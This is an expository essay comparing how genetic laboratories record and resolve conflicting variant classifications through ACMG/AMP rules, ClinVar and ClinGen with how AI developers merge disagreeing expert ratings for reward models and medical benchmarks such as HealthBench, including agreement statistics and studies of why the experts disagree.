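# Combining conflicting expert labels for AI supervision: what genetic variant classification offers

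## How genetic variants and AI outputs get their labels

A genetic variant is a difference between a person's DNA sequence and the reference sequence. To classify a variant, a laboratory or expert panel decides whether it causes a given disease. People who build AI systems rely on similar judgments from raters, who judge AI outputs or write reference answers. The raters' recorded judgments, called labels, are used to train a model or to score it on a test. In both cases, an expert weighs incomplete evidence and chooses a category, and the person who receives the result may see only that category.

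Clinical geneticists have spent more than a decade building public rules for recording disagreements between experts, settling some of them, and revising old classifications. AI developers could plausibly borrow a few of those rules. No published work seems to compare the two fields in full, so the parallels drawn here are inferences from how each field operates. The figures for each field come from its own literature.

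### One variant, from blood sample to public record

Suppose a woman of 35 has very high cholesterol, as her father did. Her doctor suspects familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder, and orders a genetic test. The laboratory sequences *LDLR*, the gene most often responsible, and finds a missense variant, which swaps one amino acid in the resulting protein for another. A geneticist there has to decide whether the variant causes the disease. The rules in this invented case are real.

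Most laboratories make that decision with *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015), a guideline that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) produced jointly with another professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The guideline has five categories.

| Category | Standard | What a clinician can do with it |
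|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | Evidence meets the strictest rules for disease-causing variants | Act on it, preferably alongside other clinical information |
| Likely pathogenic | More than 90% certainty that the variant causes disease | Act on it in combination with other evidence of the disease |
| Uncertain significance (VUS) | Evidence reaches neither "likely" category, or points both ways | Base no clinical decision on it; look for more evidence |
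| Likely benign | More than 90% certainty that the variant is harmless | Rule it out as the cause, in combination with other information |
| Benign | Evidence meets the strictest rules for harmless variants | Rule it out as the cause |

Richards and colleagues concede that the 90% line is arbitrary. They drew it because laboratories were using "likely" to mean very different things, and they add that nobody has the data to quantify the certainty for most variants. The middle category is therefore very wide. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, a newer ACMG statement, that it runs from a 10% to a 90% probability of causing disease. Some laboratories now divide it into subclasses.

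The geneticist classifies a variant using 28 criteria, 16 that count towards pathogenic and 12 that count towards benign. Each has a starting weight. The pathogenic weights, from weakest to strongest, are supporting, moderate, strong and very strong. On the benign side, an allele frequency above 5% in a large population database can be enough on its own. This means that more than one in twenty copies of the gene carry the variant.

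For the *LDLR* variant, say the geneticist finds three things:

- The variant is absent from the population databases (moderate).
- A different change at the same amino acid is an established cause of the disease (moderate).
- Several prediction programs agree that the change harms the protein (supporting, and it counts only once however many programs agree, because the programs draw on much the same data).

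One of the combining rules classifies a variant as "likely pathogenic" if it meets two moderate criteria and two supporting ones. This variant is one criterion short, so the laboratory calls it a VUS. If the woman's father and an affected aunt are later found to carry it too, that pattern of inheritance supplies the missing criterion, and the label changes to likely pathogenic.

The rules leave room for judgment. Geneticists may raise or lower a criterion's weight when the evidence is better or worse than usual, and they decide for themselves whether some of the vaguer criteria apply. Even so, the guideline spread quickly. *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which 62 of 65 responding laboratories had adopted it. A successor that adds up points is on the way, though Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues still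 expected to open a third pilot phase in March 2026 (*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*).

The patient's report lists the gene, the variant, the disease, the inheritance pattern and the classification, along with the supporting evidence. It may also recommend follow-up, in this case testing her relatives. Her doctor continues to treat her cholesterol but should not take the VUS as a diagnosis. Results like hers are common. Mighton and colleagues estimate that roughly 33% of multigene panel reports include a VUS. They recommend reporting one when it bears on a patient's symptoms and generally advise against it when the person tested has no symptoms. The classification applies to the variant rather than the patient. Richards and colleagues are firm that a laboratory should not call a variant pathogenic in one person and not in another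 merely because it fails to explain the second person's illness.

The laboratory's last step is to share its classification. *A genetic profile of hereditary neuropathies in two Southern African cohorts* illustrates the whole process. The team checked each variant against population databases, including African ones, read the literature and earlier public submissions, and applied the ACMG/AMP criteria. When a VUS fitted a patient's symptoms well, they reported it as a candidate explanation but kept the formal label "uncertain". They then submitted these variants to ClinVar.

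The US National Center for Biotechnology Information runs ClinVar, a free public archive that has been in full operation since April 2013. Each submission records who classified the variant, for which condition, when, and ideally on what evidence. When a laboratory updates its submission, the archive keeps the old version. ClinVar's *submission instructions* exclude variants that nobody has classified and classifications that are based only on computational prediction, but the staff do not check whether a classification is right. Anyone who thinks one is wrong can submit their own, with evidence, and the archive will display the conflict.

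ClinVar combines all the submissions on a variant into one aggregate classification without taking a vote. If nine laboratories submit "pathogenic" and one submits "uncertain significance", all at the same review level, the result is "Conflicting classifications of pathogenicity", with a tally of who submitted what. Differences between "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic", or between "benign" and "likely benign", do not count as conflicts. Under ClinVar's star rating system, an expert panel's classification overrides the rest.

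In mid-April 2026 ClinVar held 6,811,568 submissions on 4,487,623 variants, from 3,332 submitters in 95 countries. *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar*, an undated ACMG meeting abstract that was online by mid-2025, gives the most recent count of medically significant conflicts. It reports more than 28,000 variants that at least one submitter classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another placed in one of the other three categories. That is about 0.6% of all variants in the archive, but a conflict requires at least two submitters, and Mighton and colleagues found in January 2026 that 78% of ClinVar's variants had each been submitted by only one laboratory. Among the rest, the rate of serious conflict is closer to 3%, a rough figure because the counts come from different dates.

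ClinGen, a consortium that the US National Institutes of Health has funded since 2013, tries to resolve these conflicts. Its volunteers and staff adapt the 2015 guideline to particular genes and diseases, judge difficult variants in expert panels, and submit their verdicts to ClinVar as other contributors do, though their verdicts carry more weight. They generate no new sequencing data. Riggs, in *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*, reports that 40 of its variant panels had full approval as of April 2026 and another 36 were in development.

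### One AI answer, from expert ratings to a training target and a score

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether three weeks of back pain means he needs a scan. The chatbot drafts two answers. Answer A is that he probably doesn't need one yet, with a list of warning signs that would mean he does. Answer B starts with questions about numbness, fever and any history of cancer. Three physicians compare the answers, and two prefer A.

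Fine-tuning on reference answers is one of two main ways developers can use expert opinion to train a model. A physician writes the reply that the model should have given, and the developer adjusts the model to make that text more probable. Often only one expert has written an answer for the item, so any disagreement between experts stays hidden, much as it does for a variant with a single submitter.

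The other way uses comparisons like the one above to train a reward model, which learns to give any answer a numerical score and then serves as the judge while the developer trains the chatbot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical recipe: 50,000 to 100,000 questions, four to eight answers to each, three annotators per pair of answers. The reward model then trains to minimise

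loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the question, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, r the score, and σ a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula has a slot for a winner and a slot for a loser, and none for the physician who was outvoted.

Developers handle two-to-one splits differently. The recipe in the *Guide* discards any pair with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so with three annotators the rule, read literally, keeps only unanimous pairs and excludes the back-pain question from the reward model's training. Another option is majority voting, which *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes as the most common way to merge annotations. This gives the pair a hard label for A, which affects the reward model as much as a unanimous vote would. A soft label would instead record that A won two thirds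 of the votes, so the loss would be lowest when A scores only modestly above B. Developers can use soft labels only if someone kept the individual votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public preference datasets with several annotations per comparison for experiments of this kind.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that such merging usually happens implicitly, if at all. This can be harmless. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the researchers had three more AI judges relabel 2,400 answers to legal questions and rebuilt the training pairs from the new labels. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and flipped in only 1.2%. But those judges were language models, which may share habits that human experts do not. *Majority Vote Silences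 Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, warns that when three human annotators split two to one, we cannot tell whether they really disagree or one of them misread the post.

Expert judgments also produce evaluation scores. The simplest method is an answer key with one correct option per question. For open-ended answers, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known medical example. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the points add up to a score. The number of points attached to each criterion is also a value judgment. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, an answer gains 6 points for passing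 one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting failure.

To check the automated grader, OpenAI had physicians mark some of the same criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each being one criterion applied to one answer. Usually two physicians marked a case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This disagreement limits how closely any grader can match the physicians. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a different grader tested on this set scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Physicians tested against their own colleagues scored 0.672. A model's headline score on such a benchmark does not show how often the physicians disagreed or how closely the grader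 matched them.

ClinVar is already used as an answer key for testing AI. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants* tests AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's predictor of harmful missense variants, on genes for inherited eye disease. The researchers merged pathogenic with likely pathogenic and benign with likely benign, and dropped every variant that was uncertain or in conflict. This is a sensible way to get a clean test, but it removes the cases where a clinician would most want help. The same filter would discard nearly a third of the variants ClinVar listed for another gene, *LDLR*, in December 2025. According to *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype*, there were 4,678 in total, of which 1,128 were uncertain, 313 in conflict and 38 without a classification.

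### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement flatters raters. If nearly every answer passes, two people who tick "met" without reading will agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often raters would agree if they assigned labels at random, keeping the overall frequency of each label the same. Cohen's kappa handles two raters and Fleiss' kappa handles more. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify rubric criteria as factual, procedural or normative, and the models agreed 80% of the time. But most criteria were labeled normative, so the models would have agreed 65% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.43, which means that agreement was 43% of the way from chance to perfect.

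The same calculation makes the HealthBench physicians' agreement look weaker. Their overall pass rate was 77%, so two physicians marking passes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Assuming two graders per case, the observed 77.5% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.36. This is a rough estimate because some cases had up to five graders.

For numerical scores, researchers can use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is usually the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), clinicians reached an ICC of 0.43 with one another on MedHELM, another medical benchmark, and a jury of language models reached 0.47 with the clinicians. Researchers can also compute the share of variation that comes from the raters. Borgohain and Mariathas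 put this share at 2.4% for HealthBench, which means that few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient, though they could still have disagreed about individual items.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. It also works for ordered categories, so a disagreement between pathogenic and benign can count as more serious than one between benign and likely benign. Kappa and alpha both equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the level expected by chance.

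### The problems both fields share

Qualified people disagree fairly often. Lin and colleagues report that laboratories classify the same variant inconsistently roughly 10 to 40% of the time, depending on the study. HealthBench's disagreement rate of 22.5% falls within that range, but the similarity means little. The genetic rates are based on three or five categories and the HealthBench rate on two, and neither is corrected for chance agreement, which differs between them.

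Some items also cannot be settled on the existing evidence. Geneticists can classify such a variant as being of "uncertain significance", but physicians grading HealthBench responses must choose "met" or "not met" even when they cannot tell. Physicians separately tagged some HealthBench questions as medically ambiguous or short of context, but those tags apply to the question and don't give graders a third option.

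Labels also change as new evidence arrives. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* reassessed variants in BRCA2, a gene whose faults raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Of the 42 variants that every ClinVar submitter had called uncertain, 18 moved to likely benign or likely pathogenic on the new evidence and 24 stayed uncertain. Reference answers for medical AI can also go out of date. *EvidenceAgentBench* takes its reference conclusions from systematic reviews published since July 2026, partly so that the major commercial models cannot have seen them in training. A later trial could overturn the conclusion of one of those reviews, and a model that gave the newer answer would then lose points until someone corrected the reference answer.

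## Why laboratories disagree, and what shared evidence resolves

How often laboratories disagree depends on what counts as a disagreement. Lin and colleagues distinguish three scales. On the five-category scale any difference counts, so "pathogenic" conflicts with "likely pathogenic". The three-category scale ignores such differences in confidence, as ClinVar does, and their 10 to 40% range for disagreement is based on this scale. The medically significant scale only separates pathogenic and likely pathogenic from everything else. A split between VUS and benign does not count as a disagreement on that scale, because neither result gives a doctor grounds to treat the variant as the cause of disease.

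The measured rate of disagreement between laboratories can change tenfold depending on the scale used. Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Laboratories Collaborate to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations Submitted to ClinVar*, examined the 6,169 variants that at least two of four American clinical laboratories had classified. The laboratories agreed exactly on 3,845 and differed only in confidence, such as "benign" against "likely benign", on another 1,600. The remaining 724 were conflicts on the three-category scale, and 216 of those were medically significant. Disagreement drops similarly in two other datasets. One is from *SpadaHC*, a paper on a Spanish database of hereditary cancer variants, and the other is from SoRelle, Pascual and colleagues (2020), who examined 70 epilepsy genes in ClinVar in *Assessment of Interlaboratory Variation in the Interpretation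 of Genomic Test Results*.

| Study | Variants compared | Five categories | Three categories | Medically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues | 6,169 | 37.7% | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| *SpadaHC* | 2,469 | 31.3% | 16.4% | 3.4% |
| SoRelle and colleagues | 6,292 | 47.4% | not given | 3.2% |

Laboratories agree more often on well-studied genes. Lincoln, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories*, found medically significant conflicts in 30 of 2,006 variants, or 1.5%. They excluded research groups, small laboratories and older datasets. All 30 variants were rare, so they estimated that about 0.3% of patients would carry one.

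The medically significant scale most closely matches HealthBench's two options, so its rate of about 3% is the best comparison for the physicians' 22.5%. Even so, two laboratories would often agree by chance, because most variants are not pathogenic.

### Where the differences come from

Laboratories often hold different evidence. One that has tested a whole family may know which relatives carry a variant and which of them are ill. Rehm (2018) explains in *Rapid communication of efforts to resolve differences or update variant interpretations* that laboratories cannot easily share such details, because patients rarely consent to this during ordinary clinical testing. *Reclassification of the BRAF p.Ile208Val variant by case-level data sharing* (Grant, Hemphill and colleagues, 2018) describes a variant found in a prenatal test for a group of developmental disorders. Two laboratories agreed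 that it was a VUS, but each had cases that the other had not seen. The mother contacted one of them through ClinVar, which prompted a re-evaluation. The pooled cases, together with the variant's presence in the general population, led to its reclassification as likely benign.

Other conflicts arise because laboratories assessed a variant at different times. Early studies compared patients with a few hundred healthy people, and a variant missing from that small control group looked suspicious. Databases covering tens of thousands of people later showed that many of these variants were too common to cause a rare disease. A laboratory that has not reviewed a variant since then may still list the old classification. Sometimes a laboratory has changed its classification but the public record is out of date. The testing company Myriad Genetics reported the *BRCA1* variant c.594-2A>C as pathogenic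 and later downgraded it to VUS. The variant makes cells produce more of an alternative version of the gene's message, and that version seems to work. Lincoln and colleagues found that the other laboratories also considered it a VUS, but one reclassification had not yet reached ClinVar.

Old reviews explain only some of the disagreements, though. Of the 201 medically significant conflicts in epilepsy genes, 84 were between classifications made less than a year apart, and only 41 were between classifications made more than two years apart. One laboratory had two entries for p.Tyr1769Cys, a variant in the gene *SCN1A*, listing it as uncertain on 4 August 2017 and likely pathogenic on 16 August.

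Laboratories may also use different rules. Before 2015 many had their own classification systems, and the common guideline still leaves some details for them to decide. For recessive diseases, one of its criteria treats an "extremely low" population frequency as evidence that a variant is pathogenic. Lin and colleagues report that laboratories have set the limit at 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%. A hypothetical variant found on 0.3% of gene copies would meet the criterion under the two higher limits but not under the lowest.

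Even with identical wording, geneticists can disagree about when a criterion applies. Hovland, Al-Adhami and colleagues (2022), in *BRCA1 Norway*, describe a long argument over a benign criterion for missense variants in genes where disease comes mainly from variants that cut the protein short. Some of the Norwegian geneticists thought most of *BRCA1* qualified, since ClinVar has hardly any pathogenic missense variants outside two well-studied regions of the protein. Others replied that such variants might still exist, because folding can bring an amino acid from an apparently unimportant stretch into contact with a critical part of the protein. The argument mattered because two supporting benign criteria are enough for "likely benign", so this one could move many variants out of the VUS category. The geneticists agreed to use the criterion cautiously and to check how similar the original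 and replacement amino acids are. After the meetings, Oslo still classified c.1879G>A as likely benign, while Bergen and Tromsø classified it as uncertain.

When people have the same evidence and understand the rules, any remaining disagreement comes from expert judgment, which is hard to separate from disputes over the criteria. In the pilot of the forthcoming standards, Biesecker and colleagues asked curators to classify a deletion that removes two of a gene's coding segments. The curators split between likely pathogenic and two grades of VUS. They disagreed over whether harmful missense variants in the same region showed that the region was critical, and over how much weight to give patients with the deletion when it was more common in the population than a disease-causing variant should be.

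Some conflicts are mistakes. Two Norwegian hospitals classified the *BRCA1* variant c.457_458ins21, an insertion of 21 DNA letters, as pathogenic, and a third called it a VUS. The third hospital's software had misread the inserted letters and missed a signal that stops the protein early. Nobody noticed the error from 2016 to 2019, so the family went without the follow-up that carriers should get, though no new cancers occurred among them in that time.

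A few apparent conflicts may arise because laboratories are classifying the same variant for different diseases. Some variants in the gene *APOB* raise cholesterol and others lower it. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* reports that over 60% of *APOB* variants in ClinVar have been wrongly linked to both the high-cholesterol and the low-cholesterol condition. Two laboratories could therefore give a variant opposite classifications and each be right about the disease it assessed. No one seems to have counted how often this happens.

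### Nine laboratories and one set of rules

In theory, a common guideline should remove disagreements caused by different rules. Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues tested this in *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (2016), soon after the 2015 guideline appeared. All nine laboratories classified nine variants, and three laboratories classified each of another 90. Each laboratory classified its variants twice, once with its own methods and once with the new guideline.

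The guideline alone did not raise agreement. The laboratories fully agreed on 34% of variants, with no statistically significant difference between the guideline and their own methods. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 with their own methods and 0.70 with the guideline, so if anything the guideline did slightly worse. After emails and conference calls, the laboratories agreed on 70 of the 99 variants, which reduced five-category disagreement from 66% to 29%. Only 5% still had a medically significant conflict. Harrison and colleagues quote an initial disagreement rate of 43% for the same pilot, evidently on the three-category scale.

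Caleshu and Ashley (2016), in *Taming the genome*, a commentary on the pilot, attribute part of the problem to laboratories using the same criterion in different ways. The clarifications that Amendola and colleagues issued afterwards suggest what went wrong. One criterion gives credit when a variant produces the same amino acid change as an established pathogenic variant. They explained that the established variant must be a different DNA change, since otherwise a laboratory is using the variant's existing classification as evidence for itself. Another criterion gives credit when a variant is absent from population databases, and they warned against using it where the sequencing might have missed the variant. Harrison and colleagues add, in defence of the guideline, that the nine laboratories had not yet adopted it in their daily work.

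Practice seemed to help. Lin and colleagues report that laboratories misused the criteria less often when the consortium repeated the exercise in 2020. The five-category disagreement rate was 16% after the laboratories had reviewed 54 disputed variants and agreed on 32, so it should be compared with the earlier post-review rate of 29% rather than with 66%. Training can work faster. In *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*, 53 Chinese laboratories interpreted real patient data. Many misapplied the criteria in the first round, but after targeted training their results on a second set of cases were more consistent.

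Shared rules can also raise agreement by themselves, at least for some variants. In *Adaptation of ACMG-ClinGen Technical Standards for Copy Number Variant Interpretation Concordance* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), nine laboratories in China classified 234 copy number variants, which are deletions or duplications of longer stretches of DNA. They used their previous methods first and then a common points system, and full agreement rose from 18% to 76%. A points system may leave less room for interpretation than the 2015 guideline's combining rules, but these laboratories also started from a much lower level of agreement. The study can't show how much each factor contributed to the gain.

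### What happens when laboratories compare evidence

Harrison and colleagues studied how to resolve conflicts in classifications that patients had already received. The four laboratories picked 242 of their 724 conflicts and first checked whether any of them had already changed a classification. Then they shared internal data, explained their reasoning, and independently re-reviewed each variant with criteria based on the 2015 guideline. If they still disagreed, they talked again. This process resolved 211 of the 242 conflicts, or 87%.

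They recorded the reason for the original conflict in only 100 of the 211:

- In 36, a laboratory had classified the variant under older criteria, and a re-review with current ones resolved the difference.
- In 17, a laboratory had already changed its classification but had not updated ClinVar.
- In 33, internal data made the difference, most often data on which relatives carried the variant or on other variants found in the same patient.
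- In 14, the laboratories had used or weighted public data differently, for example by setting different frequency cut-offs.

Just over half of these 100 conflicts therefore needed only an up-to-date review or record, not anyone else's private evidence. We don't know whether the same split holds for all 242. Lin and colleagues give counts out of 242 for several of these causes, but those counts match the percentages from the 100 variants applied to all 211 resolved variants.

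In the remaining 31 conflicts, 24 of which were medically significant, the laboratories now had the same data, including the private data, but still disagreed about whether it met particular criteria. Evidence about the protein's function was involved in 48% of these cases and population data in 45%. Harrison and colleagues suggest that experts could settle more of them by writing gene-specific rules, for instance by naming the laboratory experiments that count as well established. *Harmonizing variant classification for return of results in the All of Us*, which describes work for a large US research programme, offers some support for this. Laboratories there resolved 54 differences that would have affected patients' reports, and gene-specific rules from ClinGen's panels helped resolve 18 of them.

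The Norwegian study is smaller but covers every diagnostic genetic laboratory in the country. It followed a scandal in which one hospital had treated a *BRCA2* variant, c.68-7T>A, as pathogenic, and 21 women had their breasts or ovaries removed without sufficient evidence that the variant was dangerous. The other hospitals did not consider it pathogenic, but nobody knew that they disagreed. Norway had no common database, and its privacy law treated rare variants as information that could identify a person.

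Hovland and colleagues compared the 126 *BRCA1* variants that more than one of the four laboratories had found. The laboratories disagreed on 38 of them (30%) on the five-category scale. Each laboratory then separately reassessed its own disputed variants, which resolved 20 of the conflicts and left 18 (14%). A series of video meetings resolved only five more, leaving 13 (10%). Only one of the original 38, the misread insertion, was medically significant.

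The order of those steps would matter to anyone adjudicating AI labels. If expert raters behave like these laboratories, asking each rater to re-check disputed items alone could resolve many disagreements before any meeting. This inference is based on only 38 variants in one gene, and when raters look again, there may be no new evidence for them to find.

### How much of the conflict is fixable

An 87% success rate suggests that most conflicts can be resolved, but the rate depends on which conflicts laboratories try to resolve. Harrison and colleagues gave priority to the most serious conflicts and to genes with many conflicts. Serious conflicts were harder to resolve, and the laboratories settled 79% of the medically significant ones compared with 94% of the others. If those two rates held across all 724 conflicts, the overall rate would be about 90%, so the focus on severity probably didn't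 inflate the 87% figure. The choice of genes is harder to adjust for. The laboratories settled 74 of 77 medically significant conflicts in heart disease genes but only 17 of 32 in hereditary cancer genes.

The Amendola pilot probably has the opposite bias. Lincoln and colleagues describe its variants as relatively challenging, and Caleshu and Ashley point out that choosing variants for difficulty would inflate the disagreement rate. The pilot's 66% disagreement rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often laboratories disagree about everyday results.

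The outcome also depends on who takes part. The four laboratories in Harrison's study had volunteered to share data and spend time on the problem. Hovland and colleagues cite a less encouraging Canadian project, in which eleven laboratories disagreed on 350 of 900 *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* variants. After reassessment, they reached consensus on only 75 of these (21%).

Across ClinVar as a whole, few conflicts go away. Lazareva, Barbitoff and colleagues (2024), in *Major Causes of Conflicting Interpretations of Variant Pathogenicity in Rare Disease*, tracked 2.3 million variants in disease genes from April 2018 to April 2024. ClinVar had marked 131,092 of them (5.7%) as conflicting at some point. By the end, 13,528 of these (about 10%) had a single classification again. More than half of the resolved variants ended up benign or likely benign.

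I don't think the gap between 10% and 87% reflects how hard the variants are, because nobody had asked most of the laboratories behind those 131,092 conflicts to reassess their classifications. Harrison and colleagues estimated that each variant took each laboratory one to two hours. At that rate, with two laboratories per variant, the unresolved conflicts in Lazareva's data would take roughly 235,000 to 470,000 hours. To save time, Harrison and colleagues proposed starting with whichever laboratory has the oldest or most unusual classification. ClinVar now flags some outdated records.

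Laboratories can agree on a classification and still be wrong. Caleshu and Ashley warned in 2016 that classifications need to be correct as well as consistent. Harrison's and Hovland's teams measured agreement, but neither tested the agreed classifications against later evidence.

Some findings suggest that laboratories were not simply conforming. The Norwegian laboratories resolved most of their differences before the meetings, although they knew that someone disagreed with them. In Australia, laboratories using the Shariant platform resolved differences in 17 days on average by comparing structured evidence, even without discussion, according to *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children*. Lincoln and colleagues also checked whether laboratories had copied Myriad's classifications. Copying should have made agreement higher among those that classified a variant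 after Myriad's entry appeared, but agreement was 99.1% for later classifications and 99.4% for earlier ones.

The direction of the resolutions gives more reason for caution. Of the 92 medically significant conflicts that the laboratories in Harrison's study settled, 68 ended as variants of uncertain significance (VUS), 23 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and one as likely benign. "Uncertain" was probably often the right answer, because the evidence for "pathogenic" was weak. But it is also easy to agree on, because two geneticists can both accept it while still reading the evidence quite differently, and the public record will show them as agreeing.

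Disagreements over low-penetrance variants, which lead to disease in only a small share of carriers, are the hardest to resolve with more data. Laboratories will find such a variant in patients, which suggests that it is harmful, and in many healthy people, which suggests that it isn't. Lin and colleagues describe a version of this problem in recessive enzyme disorders. A person with two copies of the variant has reduced enzyme activity but few or no symptoms. A person with one copy of it and one copy of a fully pathogenic variant may have too little enzyme activity and become ill. Some laboratories take the healthy people as proof that the variant is benign, while others call it a low-penetrance variant, a modifier or a risk allele. Lincoln and colleagues traced two conflicts in other cancer genes to the lack of standard terms and criteria for such variants.

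Better experiments resolve only some disagreements. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* identified 70 variants that leave the BRCA2 protein partly working. ClinVar had entries for 55 of them, 11 with conflicting classifications. With the new evidence, the researchers classified 14 of the 70 as likely pathogenic and 18 as likely benign, even though all 70 impair the protein. Data from more patients would give a better estimate of how much each variant raises the risk of cancer, but geneticists would still have to decide how much extra risk is enough to call a variant pathogenic.

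## Why experts who rate AI answers disagree

The laboratory studies suggest that when raters disagree about AI labels, we could give them the same evidence and ask them to reconsider. This plan relies on three assumptions.

1. Experts disagree largely because they hold different evidence.
2. Once they share the evidence, their judgments converge.
3. There is a fact for them to converge on.

Genetic laboratories come fairly close to meeting all three. Some held family data that others lacked, most of the conflicts they worked on were resolved once they shared data and updated old reviews, and a variant either raises the risk of a disease or it doesn't.

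Unlike experts who classify genetic variants, raters of AI answers normally all see the same material. Two physicians who grade a HealthBench answer read the same conversation, answer and criterion, and neither has private family histories to share. They differ in training and experience, but they share the most obvious gap in the evidence. Neither knows the patient's age, medical history or current drugs unless the patient mentioned them.

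### Where the HealthBench disagreement lies

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to work out what the 60,896 HealthBench judgments depend on. They scored each judgment as 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met" and modelled it as a sum:

judgment = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect is how much more or less often a physician passes answers than colleagues do. The criterion effect is how easy a criterion is to meet. Everything else goes into the residual.

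| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (186 people) | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (34 criteria) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh graders do not explain the disagreement. But physicians could still be strict about different things. One who is strict about emergency warnings and relaxed about tone may pass as many answers overall as a colleague with the opposite habits, and their disagreements would then be counted in the residual.

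The criterion share shows that answers meet some criteria more often than others, but it is weak evidence of whether physicians agree. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of it, depending on the method.

The remaining 81.8% is the residual, which they interpret as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus inconsistency within each physician. This overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the case. If two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the answers still goes into the residual, even though the physicians agreed.

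A rough calculation shows how much of the variation comes from disagreement between physicians. With a 77% pass rate, the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. If every case had two graders and they split on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases would be half of 0.225, or about 0.113. Disagreement would therefore make up about 64% of the total variation. That would leave about 20 points of the 81.8% as real differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

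Borgohain and Mariathas looked for patterns in the remaining disagreement and found few. Accounting for HealthBench's topic labels didn't reduce it. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. Criteria with more value-laden wording produced slightly more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of it. A model given the full text of each case did no better than chance at predicting which cases physicians would disagree on.

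### What two graders per case can show

Exactly two physicians graded the answer in 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. Two grades per answer are enough to estimate how often physicians disagree, but not to tell which of them holds the minority view or how divided the profession would be if more physicians graded the answer.

The 22.5% figure could arise in two very different ways. In the first, 87% of physicians would give the same verdict on any given case and 13% would dissent, so two physicians picked at random would disagree about 22.5% of the time. In the second, physicians would divide evenly on 45% of cases and agree completely on the rest. A random pair would then disagree on half of the divided cases, which is again 22.5% of all cases. A few more opinions per case would almost always reveal a clear majority in the first scenario, but in the second they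 would only confirm the division on the divided cases. The actual pattern is probably somewhere between the two.

No physician graded the same case twice, either, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from passing ones. Research in pathology suggests that passing differences could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies they had diagnosed earlier. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that similar inconsistency could account for 20 to 40% of the HealthBench residual, though they have no repeat ratings to test this. If they are right, some of the disagreement would disappear once raters checked their own work, as it did among the Norwegian laboratories.

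### Missing context

One explanation was clear. In a separate group judgment, physicians had tagged some HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare 8,526 cases.

| Physicians' tag for the question | Cases | Share that split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

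Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while medical uncertainty alone had no detectable effect (a factor of 1.01). This seems to support the first premise, because it suggests that physicians disagree when they lack information, which a developer can supply.

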